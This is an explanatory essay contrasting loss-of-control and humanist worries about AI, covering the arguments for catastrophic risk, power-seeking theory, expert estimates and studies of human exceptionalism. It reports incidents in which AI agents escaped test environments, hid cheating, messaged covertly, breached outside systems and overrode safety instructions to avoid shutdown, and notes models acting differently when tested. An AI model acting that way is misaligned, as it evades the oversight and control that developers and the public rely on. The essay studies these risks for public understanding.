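# Loss-of-control fears and humanist fears about AI: which harms each puts first, and where they agree on regulation

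## The two kinds of worry and the people who hold them

Two groups of people ask governments to limit artificial intelligence, for different reasons. One group fears that AI systems will grow capable enough to escape human control, after which humanity could die out or permanently lose the power to decide its own future. The other fears that, even if every machine obeyed, people would hand over more and more of their thinking, work and companionship to machines, and human life would lose much of its meaning and special standing.

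The catastrophic-risk camp consists of people whose first concern is human extinction or permanent disempowerment. Journalists often nickname the fear of losing control after Skynet, the military AI in the *Terminator* films that turns on its makers. The other worry has no settled name, but "humanist" is probably the closest. The humanist camp includes religious and secular people whose first concern is what AI does to human dignity, meaning, relationships and society.

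### Models, agents, superintelligence and alignment

An AI model, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, is a very large network of numbers. A company uses computers to adjust these numbers until the network predicts text well. This stage, called pretraining, is the most expensive and gives the model its general knowledge. In later stages, the company trains the model to answer questions, follow rules and carry out tasks, rather than writing its behaviour line by line.

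An AI agent is a model that can carry out tasks as well as answer questions. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former researcher at OpenAI (the maker of ChatGPT), compared an agent to a remote worker in a New York Times interview, *An Interview with the Herald of the Apocalypse* (Douthat, 2025). A user gives the agent a task, and it browses the web, writes and runs code, and edits documents to complete it. Agents can also start other agents to help them, so a hierarchy of agents may work on one task, as the journalist Jesse Singal explains in *How To Navigate the Increasingly Unhinged AI-Commentary Cacophony* (2026).

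Superintelligence means an AI system that outperforms people at essentially all cognitive tasks. The threshold is vague, and some writers set it higher than others. Kokotajlo reserves the word for fully autonomous systems that beat the best humans at everything.

Alignment means making an AI system's goals and behaviour match what its developers or users intend. Kokotajlo illustrated the difficulty with a call-centre employee who seems to want to solve the caller's problem but may care more about whatever determines their pay. Similarly, developers reward a model for good results in training but cannot easily tell whether it has learned the goals they intended or only behaves well when tested.

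### Two imperfect labels

The people who talk about "Skynet" are mostly outsiders. Douthat opened his interview with Kokotajlo by asking when Skynet would be fully operational, but Kokotajlo's answers dealt with training, incentives and deception. Sceptics also use the word. The philosopher Nir Eisikovits, in Fortune (2023), listed Skynet among the fanciful fears that hide subtler harms of AI. In December 2026 a writer from the FrameWorks Institute, which studies how the public understands social issues, complained in The Contrarian's *Better AI Starts With Better Framing of AI* that policymakers had discussed a group of runaway OpenAI agents as if they were characters from *Terminator 2*.

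People who hold the fear have good reason to avoid the Skynet nickname, because Skynet is hostile and the argument about loss of control does not require a hostile machine. Its stock example, which Singal repeats, is the "paperclip maximiser", an imagined machine that pursues a harmless goal so single-mindedly that it uses up everything people need to live. The film also makes the fear easy to dismiss. A computer science professor told Olle Häggström, a Swedish mathematician who holds the fear, that his arguments seemed to come from science fiction. Häggström blamed the professor's own field, replying in *The overlooked divide in the AI debate* (2026) that for decades Hollywood had shown more interest than academic computer science in where AI might lead.

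"Humanist" is more confusing because it already has other uses. Organised humanism is a movement of non-religious people with no single position on AI. The American Humanist Association's magazine published *The Case for a Human-Centered, Runaway AI* (2026), which traces the problems with today's AI to an ideology of growth, profit and private wealth. In Britain, New Humanist's *He who fights monsters... and AI* contains a warning that fear of superintelligence could push democracies towards emergency powers. New Humanist also published Devlin (2026), *Down with AI doom*, in which a professor of AI and society urges readers to resist the technology's spread. In universities, a humanist is a scholar of philosophy, history or literature.

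The humanist camp overlaps with all of these and is wider than any of them. Its religious members include the Catholic Church, which published the encyclical *Magnifica Humanitas* in May 2026. Ta Nea's *ΑΙ* (2026) reports that what troubles the Pope most about AI is the ambition to improve on human beings or go beyond them. Its secular members include the Indian novelist Arundhati Roy. The Mint column *AI versus German philosophers* (2026) quotes her fear that AI's triumph will be "a crime against humanness". She asks whether later generations, having handed their relationships and inner lives to machines, will still know the pain and pleasure of solving an equation or making art. Religious and secular humanists do not always trust the foundations of each other's views. In Blaze Media's *The question of the AI age* (2026), a religious conservative argues that technology is discrediting the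 justifications for human existence that thinkers once built without God.

A further group, the AI ethics camp, is easy to confuse with the humanists. Its members put harms that AI already causes, such as biased hiring software and facial recognition, mass surveillance, the exploitation of workers and the environmental cost of data centres, ahead of hypothetical ones. If engineers removed all bias from a program that screens job applicants, much of the ethics camp's complaint would go away, but a humanist could still object that a machine should not be judging a person at all. In practice the two groups overlap. Devlin, for example, writes for a humanist magazine, and she also worries about the people who mine the raw materials, moderate the output or live near the data centres.

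### Where the camps sit among the factions

Katie McQue sorted the participants in the American debate into factions in *The AI safety debate is confusing*, a September 2026 guide written for the US public broadcaster NPR and carried by Texas Public Radio. The last column of the table matches her factions to the two camps.

| Faction | Main position | Prominent figures | Nearest camp |
|---|---|---|---|
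| Effective accelerationists and the "tech right" | Build AI faster; regulation slows innovation and helps China | David Sacks, Marc Andreessen | Neither |
| Populist right | AI companies threaten jobs, children, and traditional and religious values | Steve Bannon, Tucker Carlson | Largely humanist |
| Safetyists | Autonomous machines could cause catastrophe or extinction | Geoffrey Hinton, Daniel Kokotajlo | Catastrophic-risk |
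| Effective altruists | Maximise humanity's long-term welfare, and so reduce extinction risks | Eliezer Yudkowsky, Holden Karnofsky | Catastrophic-risk |
| AI ethics | Deal with the harms AI causes now | Timnit Gebru | Neither, with some humanist overlap |
| AI as normal technology | AI is powerful but ordinary | Arvind Narayanan, Sayash Kapoor | Neither |

Narayanan and Kapoor named the last faction in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They also call electricity and the internet "normal", so they do not use the word to mean unimportant. They reject treating AI as something like a separate species, which they say both utopian and dystopian writers do.

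McQue separates safetyists from effective altruists because, she says, the altruists mostly provide money while the safetyists do research and campaign. This distinction seems weak, since she lists Yudkowsky among the altruists even though he co-founded a research institute and is one of the best-known campaigners against superintelligence. Both factions put the same harm first.

The guide has no entry for humanists. It includes Bannon and Carlson, who voice part of the humanist worry, but no group that would fit a secular novelist or a philosopher of mind. Other classifications have the same gap. AFP's *Doomers and boosters* (The Standard, 2026) divides the field into doomers, boosters and a cautious middle. The New York Times article *How AI risks are deepening divisions across Silicon Valley and Washington* (2026) sorts people by whether they want to slow AI down, speed it up or do something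 in between. Sorting by speed suits people who fear that AI's capabilities will grow faster than our ability to control them. It suits humanists less well, because a slow replacement of human company by machine company would trouble them about as much as a fast one.

Häggström instead divides the critics by whether they think AI is dangerous because it is not intelligent enough or because it is becoming too intelligent, which he considers their deepest disagreement. The first group talks about biased loan decisions, damage to human language and the false statements that models produce with confidence ("hallucinations"). Some dismiss the models as "stochastic parrots". The second group, which includes Häggström, looks at the pace of progress and asks what happens once AI can contest human control. He used to think the two groups could form a common front against the AI companies, but he now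 doubts it.

The record of 2026 supports Häggström on capability. His main example is Claude Mythos Preview, a model that the AI company Anthropic unveiled in April and kept from the general public because it was so good at breaking into computer systems. Nobody can attribute that danger to a lack of competence. Häggström's complaint that his opponents seldom offer arguments is too sweeping, but it has some force against the science writer Philip Ball, who holds in *We're all going to die, but not from AI* (Prospect, 2026) that the real reply to the warnings concerns their framing and not their probabilities. Ball has a fair point about whom the media treat as experts, but it does not settle how capable the systems will become.

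Humanists are on both sides of this divide. At a Harvard panel on what makes people distinctively human, covered in the Harvard Gazette's *Is there a philosopher in the house?* (2026), Ken Archer of Microsoft argued that language models lack something basic that the philosopher Martin Heidegger called "thrownness", the condition of finding oneself in a world one did not choose. Archer thinks this condition lets people adapt when the world frustrates them. A chess program never needs to adapt in this way, because the rules of chess are fixed. Eisikovits also thought that AI would not blow up the world, but he feared that people would lose their judgement and critical thinking as they adopted it uncritically for one narrow purpose after another.

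The German philosopher Rüdiger Safranski, by contrast, accepts that machines will outdo people in many if not all intellectual domains, according to the column in Mint. He thinks spirit is what makes people special, and he denies that machines have it. He fears that people will mistake an ever better imitation of humanity for the real thing.

Humanists can disagree this much about the machines because the harm they fear begins when people hand something over to one. People may do that with a poor machine because it is convenient, or with an excellent one because they prefer it. Rapid progress in AI therefore weakens the argument of a critic who calls the models stupid, but it leaves much of the humanist case intact and may even strengthen it.

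Many people hold both worries. *Will Conservatives Constrain the Machines?* (The American Conservative, 2026) begins with the end of human civilisation and goes on to the values, institutions and way of life that conservatives want to keep. Organisations from both camps endorsed *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026), including Pause AI and ControlAI, which campaign on loss of control, and the Congress of Christian Leaders and the Institute for Family Studies. The camps differ in which harm they put first, and some people would have trouble saying which one they do.

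### September 2026

The catastrophic-risk camp brought the dispute to the front pages. In July a swarm of OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and tools. On 8 September Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, resigned from Anthropic, the maker of Claude. Yeni Şafak reported in *Anthropic researcher quits over 'irresponsible' AI race* (2026) that he had spent three years on pretraining at Anthropic and OpenAI. In posts on X he accused both companies of racing towards self-improving superintelligence and wrote that the people building AI believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade.

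Coxon left after four months, before any of his Anthropic shares vested, according to Mint's *Researcher Jacob Coxon who warned 'AI could kill us all'* (2026). That weakens the suspicion that he was promoting his employer's product. His testimony is limited, though, because he said he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to beat a competitor and was worried about what the pressure to win would lead to. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment work at Anthropic and stayed there, publicly backed him. Common Dreams (2026) quotes Hubinger estimating a more than 10 percent chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade, and admitting that the company has no plan yet for aligning a superintelligence.

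Ball pointed out that none of this was new; the philosopher Nick Bostrom had published a book-length warning in 2014. Ball guesses that Coxon's posts were the last straw after unease had long been building about the pace of AI and its effects on people's lives. If he is right, worries closer to the humanist kind helped a warning about extinction reach an audience.

Four days after the resignation, Anthropic's chief executive called for a slowdown. Amodei (2026) gave two reasons in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. AI had begun to speed up its own development, and the Hugging Face attack had shown him what a more capable swarm with the same faults might do. He proposed that outside evaluators work inside each AI company with access similar to an employee's, that companies in democracies agree on safety standards and limits to the rate of progress, and that governments then seek a wider agreement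 that includes authoritarian states. He did not ask anyone to halt training. The dangers he listed at the start were loss of control, cyberattacks, bioterrorism and economic disruption. He did not list harm to people's relationships or sense of meaning. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind soon voiced agreement.

President Trump told reporters in Ireland that weekend that the warnings were exaggerated and that "whoever wins AI, wins", as WYSO reported in *Trump downplays calls for AI slowdown* (2026). On Monday 14 September he wrote that the only guardrail AI needs is a strong and smart president, then called the risks a hoax. Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House, argued that hasty regulation would lose the race to China. David Sacks, who co-chairs Trump's council of science advisers, told the companies to slow down on their own if their unreleased models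 frightened them, adding that fear of lawsuits gave them a selfish motive to do so.

The refusal crossed party lines. Bannon and the socialist senator Bernie Sanders headlined the same Pro-Human Assembly in Washington that week. But Johnson sent the House home to campaign for the midterm elections, which made legislation unlikely before the new Congress sits in January 2027. In November Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), which sets out the principles he wants an AI law to follow.

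## Loss of control: the argument and the evidence

Red Hot Cyber's *Over 10% Chance AI Could Wipe Out Humanity, Says Anthropic Researcher* (2026) precedes its account of Evan Hubinger's warning with a passage from *Terminator 2*. In it, a military computer called Skynet goes online, learns at an accelerating rate and becomes self-aware. When the authorities panic and order a shutdown, Skynet disobeys and fires its missiles at Russia.

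The catastrophic-risk camp's argument does not depend on most of the film's plot. The machine need not be hostile. It also need not be conscious, because the argument concerns what a system does. In both the film and the argument, people try to switch the system off and it acts to stop them. In the argument, it does so because it cannot finish its task if it is off.

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, whose 40 members the UN General Assembly appointed, describes loss of control as a situation in which people cannot reliably direct, constrain or stop an autonomous AI system (*Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026*, 2026). By this definition, a company could lose control of an agent for an afternoon and then regain it. The claim that AI could cause human extinction or permanent disempowerment is much stronger. Grey and Segerie (2025), in *The AI Risk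 Spectrum*, call a disaster catastrophic if it affects roughly a tenth of the world's population but allows recovery, and existential if humanity could never recover its full potential.

They also separate misalignment from misuse. A terrorist who used an obedient AI to design a virus might kill millions of people without anyone losing control of the AI. People could also lose influence slowly while every system worked as intended. The argument below is about systems that act against their developers' intentions.

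### Four premises and a cancer cure

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith has given a leading version of the argument, which Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, sets out and criticises. In a shortened form it has four premises:

1. Developers will build AI systems far more capable than people.
2. The goals of some of these systems will differ from what their developers intended.
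3. Most goals give a capable system reasons to gain resources and avoid shutdown. Philosophers call this claim instrumental convergence.
4. If such a system acted on those reasons, people could not regain control.

Carlsmith also spells out that companies will have strong incentives to build the systems, and that permanent disempowerment would be an existential catastrophe.

An example from the computer scientist Stuart Russell shows how the premises combine. Suppose developers ask a superintelligent system to cure cancer as quickly as possible. Within hours it has read all the biomedical literature and proposed millions of untested compounds. The developers wanted a cure that left people unharmed, but they asked only for a quick one. The quickest way to test the compounds is on people with tumours, so within weeks the system has induced tumours in every living person.

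Russell's story ends there, but it is easy to extend to the other two premises. More laboratories, computers and money would speed up the trials, and a shutdown would end them, so the system has reason to acquire resources and to keep itself running. It would have much the same reasons if its task were to prove theorems. When doctors notice the tumours and try to intervene, the system has already predicted their attempt and plans better than they do, though it bears them no ill will.

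### Will anyone build such a system?

At the end of 2025, Mohamed El Louadi of the University of Tunis published *Humanity in the Age of AI*, a blunt denial of the danger. El Louadi (2025) traces the fear to the mathematician I. J. Good, who argued in 1965 that a machine better than people at designing machines would design a still better one, and so on in an "intelligence explosion". El Louadi looked for three things he thinks the danger requires: sustained self-improvement, autonomous strategic awareness, and lethal misalignment that nobody can fix. He found no record of any of them.

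He had the most evidence on self-improvement. Experiments had produced modest gains over one or two cycles and then levelled off. Human researchers had devised every major advance in model design. Performance had risen smoothly as companies bought more computing power. Annual spending on research had grown from $52 billion to a projected $250 billion, while the yearly gain on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, had fallen from 16.1 points in 2021 to 3.6 in 2025.

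The exam figures are weak evidence because scores cannot exceed 100 percent, so gains have to shrink near the top. The smooth curves are also weak support for El Louadi's argument, since progress can pass the human level without a sudden jump. A system also does not have to be better than people at everything to be dangerous. CBS News' *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"* quotes Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, who wrote in September 2026 that an AI becomes very useful or very dangerous once it surpasses enough human abilities.

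El Louadi's picture of a field in which people supply all the ideas also now looks out of date. In the same essay Pachocki wrote that OpenAI's internal results had made him more confident that progress could extend into recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems, according to Financial Express' *'AI could kill all humans'*. Dario Amodei of Anthropic cited AI's growing role in its own development as a reason to slow down. Full recursive self-improvement, with little human input, had not happened by September, as Attack of the Fanboy's *Why Did Anthropic Researcher Jacob Coxon Resign?* notes, so El Louadi can still say that nobody has seen an intelligence explosion.

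### Would its goals differ from the intended ones?

Small cases of mistaken goals are easy to find, and Thorstad describes several. Researchers rewarded one agent for reducing the number of dry tomatoes it could see, and it learned to put a bucket over its head and stopped watering them. This is reward mis-specification, in which developers reward a proxy for what they want. In goal misgeneralisation, the reward is fine but the system learns a goal that matches it only in training. For example, one agent learned to open chests with keys, but in an environment full of keys it collected them and ignored the chests.

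Thorstad does not think such cases support the second premise in the form the argument needs. A system that gave slightly too much weight to whether people drink green tea would be misaligned but harmless. The argument needs a system that gives far too little weight to human disempowerment, or so much weight to another goal that it outweighs the harm. His examples of failure mostly involve very simple programs, whereas language models learn from text covering nearly all of human knowledge and understand a good deal about morality. When he gave Russell's cancer task to GPT-4o, an old OpenAI model, and asked whether it would infect everyone with tumours, it refused and gave the right reasons.

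This is a good answer to anyone who thinks that a superintelligence would misread an instruction as a child might. But it shows only that the model can recognise a wrong action when asked about it, not what an agent will do after hours of failure at a hard task. OpenAI's investigation of its agents' attack on Hugging Face is more informative about that. According to Engadget's *OpenAI details the failures that led to Hugging Face breach*, some agents objected to parts of the work on ethical grounds, and others carried on in their place. At least some of the agents therefore recognised that parts of the work were wrong, but this did not stop the attack.

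Thorstad also expects goals to misgeneralise less as systems become more capable and train in more varied environments. The UN panel differs on which failures matter most. In a passage quoted in Common Dreams' *After OpenAI Cyberattack, UN Panel Warns Current Guardrails Are 'Unraveling'*, it contrasts ordinary errors with a capable system consistently pursuing a goal that conflicts with the user's. More skill reduces ordinary errors, but it can also make a system more effective at pursuing a bad goal. Both views could be right about different systems, and greater capability may make a bad goal less likely to form but more dangerous when it does.

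Thorstad's argument about scale is stronger. An agent that breaks rules to pass a test has a misaligned goal, but this is far less extreme than valuing the test above human civilisation.

### Would it seek power?

In 2012 the philosopher Nick Bostrom argued that some intermediate aims would make an agent more likely to achieve a wide range of final goals in a wide range of situations, so many intelligent agents would probably pursue them. He called this instrumental convergence. Thorstad argues that agents do not always pursue an aim just because it is useful. Money would help him achieve many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank tomorrow even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the law. Very few of the people who do pursue money try to rule the world. The argument for loss of control therefore depends on what Thorstad calls Catastrophic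 Goal Pursuit, the claim that many intelligent agents would seek power to a degree that would permanently disempower humanity.

Alexander Turner and colleagues tried to put the idea on a mathematical footing in 2021. They model an agent that moves between a finite number of states and collects a reward R(s) in each state s. The agent counts later rewards for less, using a discount factor γ between 0 and 1. V\*(s) is the most it can collect from s onwards. They define its power in s as

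Power(s) = ((1 − γ) / γ) × E[V\*(s) − R(s)]

where E is the average over the reward functions that the agent might have. Subtracting R(s) leaves out the reward for the agent's present position, and the fraction stops the quantity from growing without limit as γ approaches 1. Power in this sense is the ability to do well later, whatever the agent turns out to value.

The agent now chooses between a room on the left, a room on the right and a shutdown state that it can never leave. If it values shutdown at 3, the best states on the left at 2 and the best on the right at 1, it will shut down. Swapping the value of shutdown with that of a state in either room makes a patient agent stay on. Each room has several states and shutdown has only one, so most ways of shuffling the values favour staying on. Turner and colleagues proved more generally that, under most shufflings, keeping more options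 open is at least as likely to be the best choice.

Thorstad accepts the proof but doubts that we can learn much from it about real machines. Power as Turner and colleagues define it would be just as useful to a system whose goal was to save whales. To connect this kind of power to human disempowerment, they conjecture that the best strategies tend to involve gathering resources at the expense of others, but they give little argument for this.

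Thorstad also constructs a case in which counting states goes wrong. He replaces the shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states where the agent can count sheep but can never leave. Dreamland offers more possible futures than either room, so by the theorem most agents should go there. If they would, developers have an easy way to retire a dangerous machine. But if a clever agent would refuse because counting sheep for ever is much like being off, then the number of states is a poor guide to what agents will do.

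Thorstad's last objection is that values are not acquired at random. He would rather help an old woman across the road than rob her. Robbing her and other possible crimes outnumber that one kind act, but he argues that this doesn't make it luck that he is not a criminal, because his upbringing and capacity to learn shaped his values. Similarly, developers train a system towards some goals and away from others.

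This seems right as a criticism of the theorem, but the argument for loss of control does not depend on the theorem. It requires only that some of the systems companies actually train will seek power on a dangerous scale. Thorstad's bank example works because he has scruples. Whether a machine would have scruples, and keep them when they interfered with its task, depends on its goals. The dispute about power-seeking is therefore largely about the second premise and what training does in practice.

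There is some evidence for the weaker claim, that agents pursue useful intermediate aims without being told to. The OpenAI agents escaped their restricted environment as a step towards cheating on an evaluation. According to Rudaw, a Kurdish news network, the UN panel's preliminary report of July 2026 found that AI systems in laboratory settings had overridden their own safety instructions to avoid shutdown. Neither finding establishes Catastrophic Goal Pursuit.

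### Could people switch it off?

The obvious objection to the fourth premise is that people can turn an AI off, and people did stop the attack on Hugging Face. Field (2025) surveyed 111 AI experts in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, and 35 percent agreed that people can always just turn off AIs that behave badly.

But people must notice a problem before they can stop it, and a capable system could hide its activity, copy itself to other computers or resist being stopped. Engadget's timeline is not encouraging. OpenAI's staff first noticed the agents' unauthorised access in May and blocked it, but the agents kept finding other ways to the internet through May and June. In early July their activity caused an outage, and the people who handled it did not know that the agents had been using the affected software to send each other messages.

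A sceptic can fairly reply that OpenAI's defences were poor and that companies will build better ones. The UN panel agrees that OpenAI overlooked basic cybersecurity, but it worries more about whether safeguards designed today will work once agents can understand and plan around them. Paul Christiano, a former head of alignment at OpenAI who joined its board in September, expects people to lose control of a superintelligence permanently unless alignment becomes more robust, and says that most people could die as a result. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) quotes his statement.

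The premise may also fail because disempowerment need not be an existential catastrophe. The philosopher Adam Bales, whom Thorstad cites, distinguishes three meanings of the term and argues that many of the outcomes they cover would fall well short of one. People might lose control over some important systems and still keep much of what they value.

### The incidents of 2026

The Hugging Face attack began with an internal test of how well OpenAI's agents could find and exploit security flaws. Around 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, according to dpa-AFX's *UN Panel Calls For Stronger Safeguards As AI Agents Advance*. They hid their attempts to cheat, and some "sacrificed" themselves for the group. Hindustan Times' *UN panel raises questions about the way AI models are currently trained* adds that the models were trying to get the answers to a test and were probably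 not acting out of malice.

Yoshua Bengio, who co-chairs the UN panel, said that three conditions for loss of control had come together over the summer in a real system outside the laboratory: a misaligned goal, the capability to pursue it, and an environment that allowed it. He added that misaligned goals had been observed in other cases too. By the panel's definition, OpenAI arguably lost control of some agents for a few weeks, because it tried and failed to constrain them reliably. The panel does not predict a severe loss of control, but it also refuses to treat the uncertainty as a sign that people will stay in charge. This seems the right way to read a single well-documented case.

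Anthropic has had cases like OpenAI's. Eastern Eye's *Why are companies unable to do anything* reports that in July the company disclosed three incidents in which Claude models got onto the internet from other organisations' test environments and gained unauthorised access to real computer systems. Anthropic had switched off the models' usual cybersecurity safeguards for the tests, and the environments were misconfigured. The UK's AI Security Institute also reported that Claude Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions on the live internet during the institute's own tests.

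These incidents are weak evidence of how often publicly sold products misbehave, because the testers had deliberately removed protections. They do show that such behaviour is not limited to one company, and that mistakes in setting up a test can turn an experiment into an attack on somebody else's computers.

The most authoritative assessment of the wider danger, the International AI Safety Report (2026), appeared in February, before all this. Bengio also chairs that report, and more than 100 experts contributed to it. According to Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026), the report concluded that today's systems could not cause humanity to lose control. Axios adds that they would have to become much better at long-term planning, hiding their actions, evading oversight, getting into real-world systems and resisting shutdown.

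The summer's incidents do not overturn that conclusion, but the agents showed early forms of several of these abilities. The report also found that some models can tell a test from real use and change their behaviour accordingly, which makes a good test result weaker evidence of safety. In Transformer's *Yoshua Bengio* (2026), Bengio said that a number of concerns had been "only theoretical until this year".

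El Louadi described the models of 2025 as lacking the properties that would make catastrophe plausible, and he attributed their false statements to overconfident pattern-matching rather than deception. The incidents do not fit that description well, because they involve agents that coordinate, hide what they are doing and knowingly break safety instructions. Whether these agents have "strategic awareness" depends partly on how the term is defined, but there is now some evidence for it.

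El Louadi is right that nobody has observed lethal misalignment that is beyond repair. But it makes little sense to wait for such evidence because, as Grey and Segerie point out, people cannot learn from an existential catastrophe and do better next time. El Louadi also charges that talk of extinction diverts attention from the power of large companies. This could be true even if the risk is real.

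### How likely is it?

Researchers use "p(doom)" for a person's estimate of the probability that AI causes an existential catastrophe. In the best-known current estimate, Hubinger puts the chance of human extinction within a decade at more than 10 percent. Financial Express notes that this is his personal view and that he considers the risk from today's models low.

Hubinger's two judgements are compatible because his larger number is about systems that do not exist yet. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025), for which he was one of the internal reviewers, assessed the company's models of summer 2025 and found a "very low, but not fully negligible" risk that their misaligned actions would contribute substantially to a later catastrophe.

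Carlsmith reached his estimate by giving each step of his argument a probability and multiplying them, according to *Power seeking AI and existential risk*, a summary on the Effective Altruism Forum. He first put the risk by 2070 at about 5 percent, then raised it a year later to more than 10 percent. Differences at each step compound when the probabilities are multiplied. Someone who gives each of four steps an 80 percent chance, assuming the earlier ones hold, gets 41 percent, while someone who gives each step 50 percent gets about 6 percent.

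| Who | Estimate | Of what | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roman Yampolskiy, AI safety researcher | 99.99% | Existential catastrophe | Axios |
| Dario Amodei, Anthropic | 25% | Things going "really, really badly" | Axios |
| Elon Musk | Up to about 20% | AI catastrophe | Axios |
| Geoffrey Hinton, AI pioneer | 10–20% | Human extinction | Axios |
| Evan Hubinger, Anthropic | Over 10% | All humans killed within a decade | CBS News |
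| Joe Carlsmith | About 5%, later over 10% | Existential catastrophe by 2070 | *Power seeking AI and existential risk* |
| Yann LeCun, AI pioneer | Effectively zero | Existential catastrophe | Field |

The figures measure different things. Some count only deaths, others include any permanent loss of control, and several have no date. Hinton himself told CNN that anybody who gives such a number is "just making a wild guess". Inside an AI company, as Axios explains, 10 percent can be shorthand for great uncertainty about an unprecedented technology, while the public hears it as it would hear an airline announce a one-in-ten chance of a crash. The public's reading is not unreasonable, because any aircraft would be grounded if the person responsible for preventing a crash honestly put the chance at 10 percent, even as a rough guess.

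Field cites the AI Impacts survey of thousands of AI researchers, in which roughly 40 percent of respondents put the chance of catastrophic outcomes above 10 percent. The survey predates the events of 2026, and Field warns that results only a few years old may no longer hold.

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) takes the most extreme position. El Louadi, a hostile reader, says that it follows the same reasoning as earlier writers but treats the conclusion as certain, that it relies on philosophical argument and thought experiments, and that it leads to calls for a moratorium. The title's claim is about what would happen if someone built superintelligence, so El Louadi's evidence that none exists yet does not count against it. Thorstad's objections do count against it, because near-certainty about the conclusion requires near-certainty about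 every premise, and the evidence on the second and third premises supports serious concern but not that much confidence.

Field tried to find out why the experts disagree and found that their answers fell into two clusters. Some regard AI as a controllable tool, and tend to say that future systems will have no goals of their own and that people can turn them off. Others regard it as an uncontrollable agent and expect it to develop drives towards self-preservation. Despite this split, 77 percent of all respondents agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks.

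Many respondents did not know the argument they were judging, as 63 percent had never heard of instrumental convergence or had only heard the name. People who knew more about alignment research tended to worry more. Among those familiar with "scalable oversight", the study of how to supervise systems more capable than their supervisors, 15 percent thought people could always turn AIs off, compared with 41 percent of the rest.

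Field suggests that some scepticism comes from unfamiliarity more than from real disagreement. The data support this only modestly. Only about a tenth of the people Field contacted replied, and most of the safety researchers in the sample came from a single fellowship programme. The correlation between knowing about instrumental convergence and rejecting the view that the risks are overstated was weak, at 0.23. People who already worry about AI are also more likely to read about alignment. When Field gave respondents short texts on AI risk, their opinions hardly changed. Thorstad knows the literature on instrumental convergence in detail and remains unconvinced.

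## Human exceptionalism: what is claimed for people and denied to machines

The argument for loss of control concerns what machines might do. It takes for granted that humanity should survive and stay in charge. Most people would never ask why, but some of those who build AI do ask. The humanist answer is that human beings have a moral standing that machines lack and that performance cannot confer. This is human exceptionalism, and people often run three different claims together under that name:

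- **Capacity:** people can do things that machines cannot.
- **Standing:** people have a worth that does not depend on how well they perform.
- **Authority:** people ought to stay in charge of the decisions that shape human life.

A person can hold one of these claims without the others. The philosopher Rüdiger Safranski, for example, has given up much of the claim about capacity but keeps the claim about standing. A campaigner against superintelligence may defend human authority only because the machines are dangerous.

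### Capacity, and the proof of the Riemann hypothesis

The Stanford psychologist Benoît Monin points out in Simmons's *In an Age of Ubiquitous AI* (2023) that when people compared themselves with animals, they named language, reason and logic as their defining traits. Mathematics is a good test of whether those traits still set people apart, because it consists of reasoning and a proof is either valid or not.

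In 1859 Bernhard Riemann proposed that the zeta function equals zero only at the negative even integers and at complex numbers whose real part is 1/2. The proposal determines how closely mathematicians can estimate the number of primes up to a given size, and many other results depend on it. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof he had developed with Claude. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. Two independent groups of Lean experts confirmed it the next day, according to Hindustan Times' *AI has conquered mathematics' greatest challenge* (2026), which counts the problem among hundreds of long-standing ones that people have solved with AI since September.

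A defender of the capacity claim could reply that Alpöge was in charge. His announcement, which the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz reprints in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, partly supports this. Alpöge chose the approach, which combined two ideas that had worked together in a simpler setting, and found the right situation to try it in. But he also writes that Claude "far outpaced" him near the end, and International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) adds that some of Claude's advances went beyond his command of the mathematics. Another mathematician, Alessandro Maria Masullo, has a 900-page draft of a proof written without AI. If his proof holds up, it would show that people could have solved the problem too, but it would not support the claim that machines cannot.

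Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* raises the better doubt that the ability may not extend far beyond abstract fields such as mathematics and coding, so a model that settles the hardest theorems might still struggle to plan a wedding. This may well be right, but it reduces the capacity claim to a list of things machines cannot do yet, and they have now done one that many people expected to stay on the list. In *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis*, the mathematician Kit Yates says he thinks people will remember the proof as the moment they realised that AI had overtaken them in arguably the most difficult of human mental endeavours (Yates, 2026).

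The Oxford mathematician James Maynard was "super excited" by the result but found it slightly unsatisfying that the proof came from AI, and he noted that no human yet fully understands it. His reaction suggests that mathematicians want a proof to help them understand why a statement is true, as well as establish that it is. Solving more problems will not show whether Claude understands anything in that sense, because that is a question about its inner life.

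Palladium's *Make Yourself Human Again* (2023) asks what is left for humanity if AI will be better than people at every task, from industry to philosophy, and describes this as a crisis for humanism. It is a crisis only for those who value people for their abilities.

### How people redraw the line

Monin and his colleague Erik Santoro noticed that people grew defensive when discussing AI's victories at the board game Go, pointing to what the machine could not do or saying that it was not really intelligent. Social identity researchers hold that people define their own group by contrast with others, and the two wondered whether people had begun to define humans by contrast with AI. Santoro and Monin (2023) tested this in five studies with 5,111 participants.

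They began with 20 human attributes. Ten were things AI could also do, such as using language and logic, remembering, and recognising faces. The other ten seemed distinctively human: having culture, beliefs, a sense of humour, desires, a personality and relationships, being moral, being spiritual, and feeling happiness and love. A survey of 200 people confirmed the division. They rated humans above AI on all 20 attributes, but the gap was small for the first ten and large for the rest.

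In the main test, about 800 people read either an article called "The Artificial Intelligence Revolution" or one about the remarkable attributes of trees, then rated how essential various attributes are to being human. Those who had read about AI rated the distinctively human attributes as more essential than the others did. Santoro and Monin call this the AI Effect. Further studies examined whether it came from treating a non-human thing as human-like, or from participants guessing what the researchers wanted. In the last study, merely mentioning that AI was advancing was enough to produce the effect.

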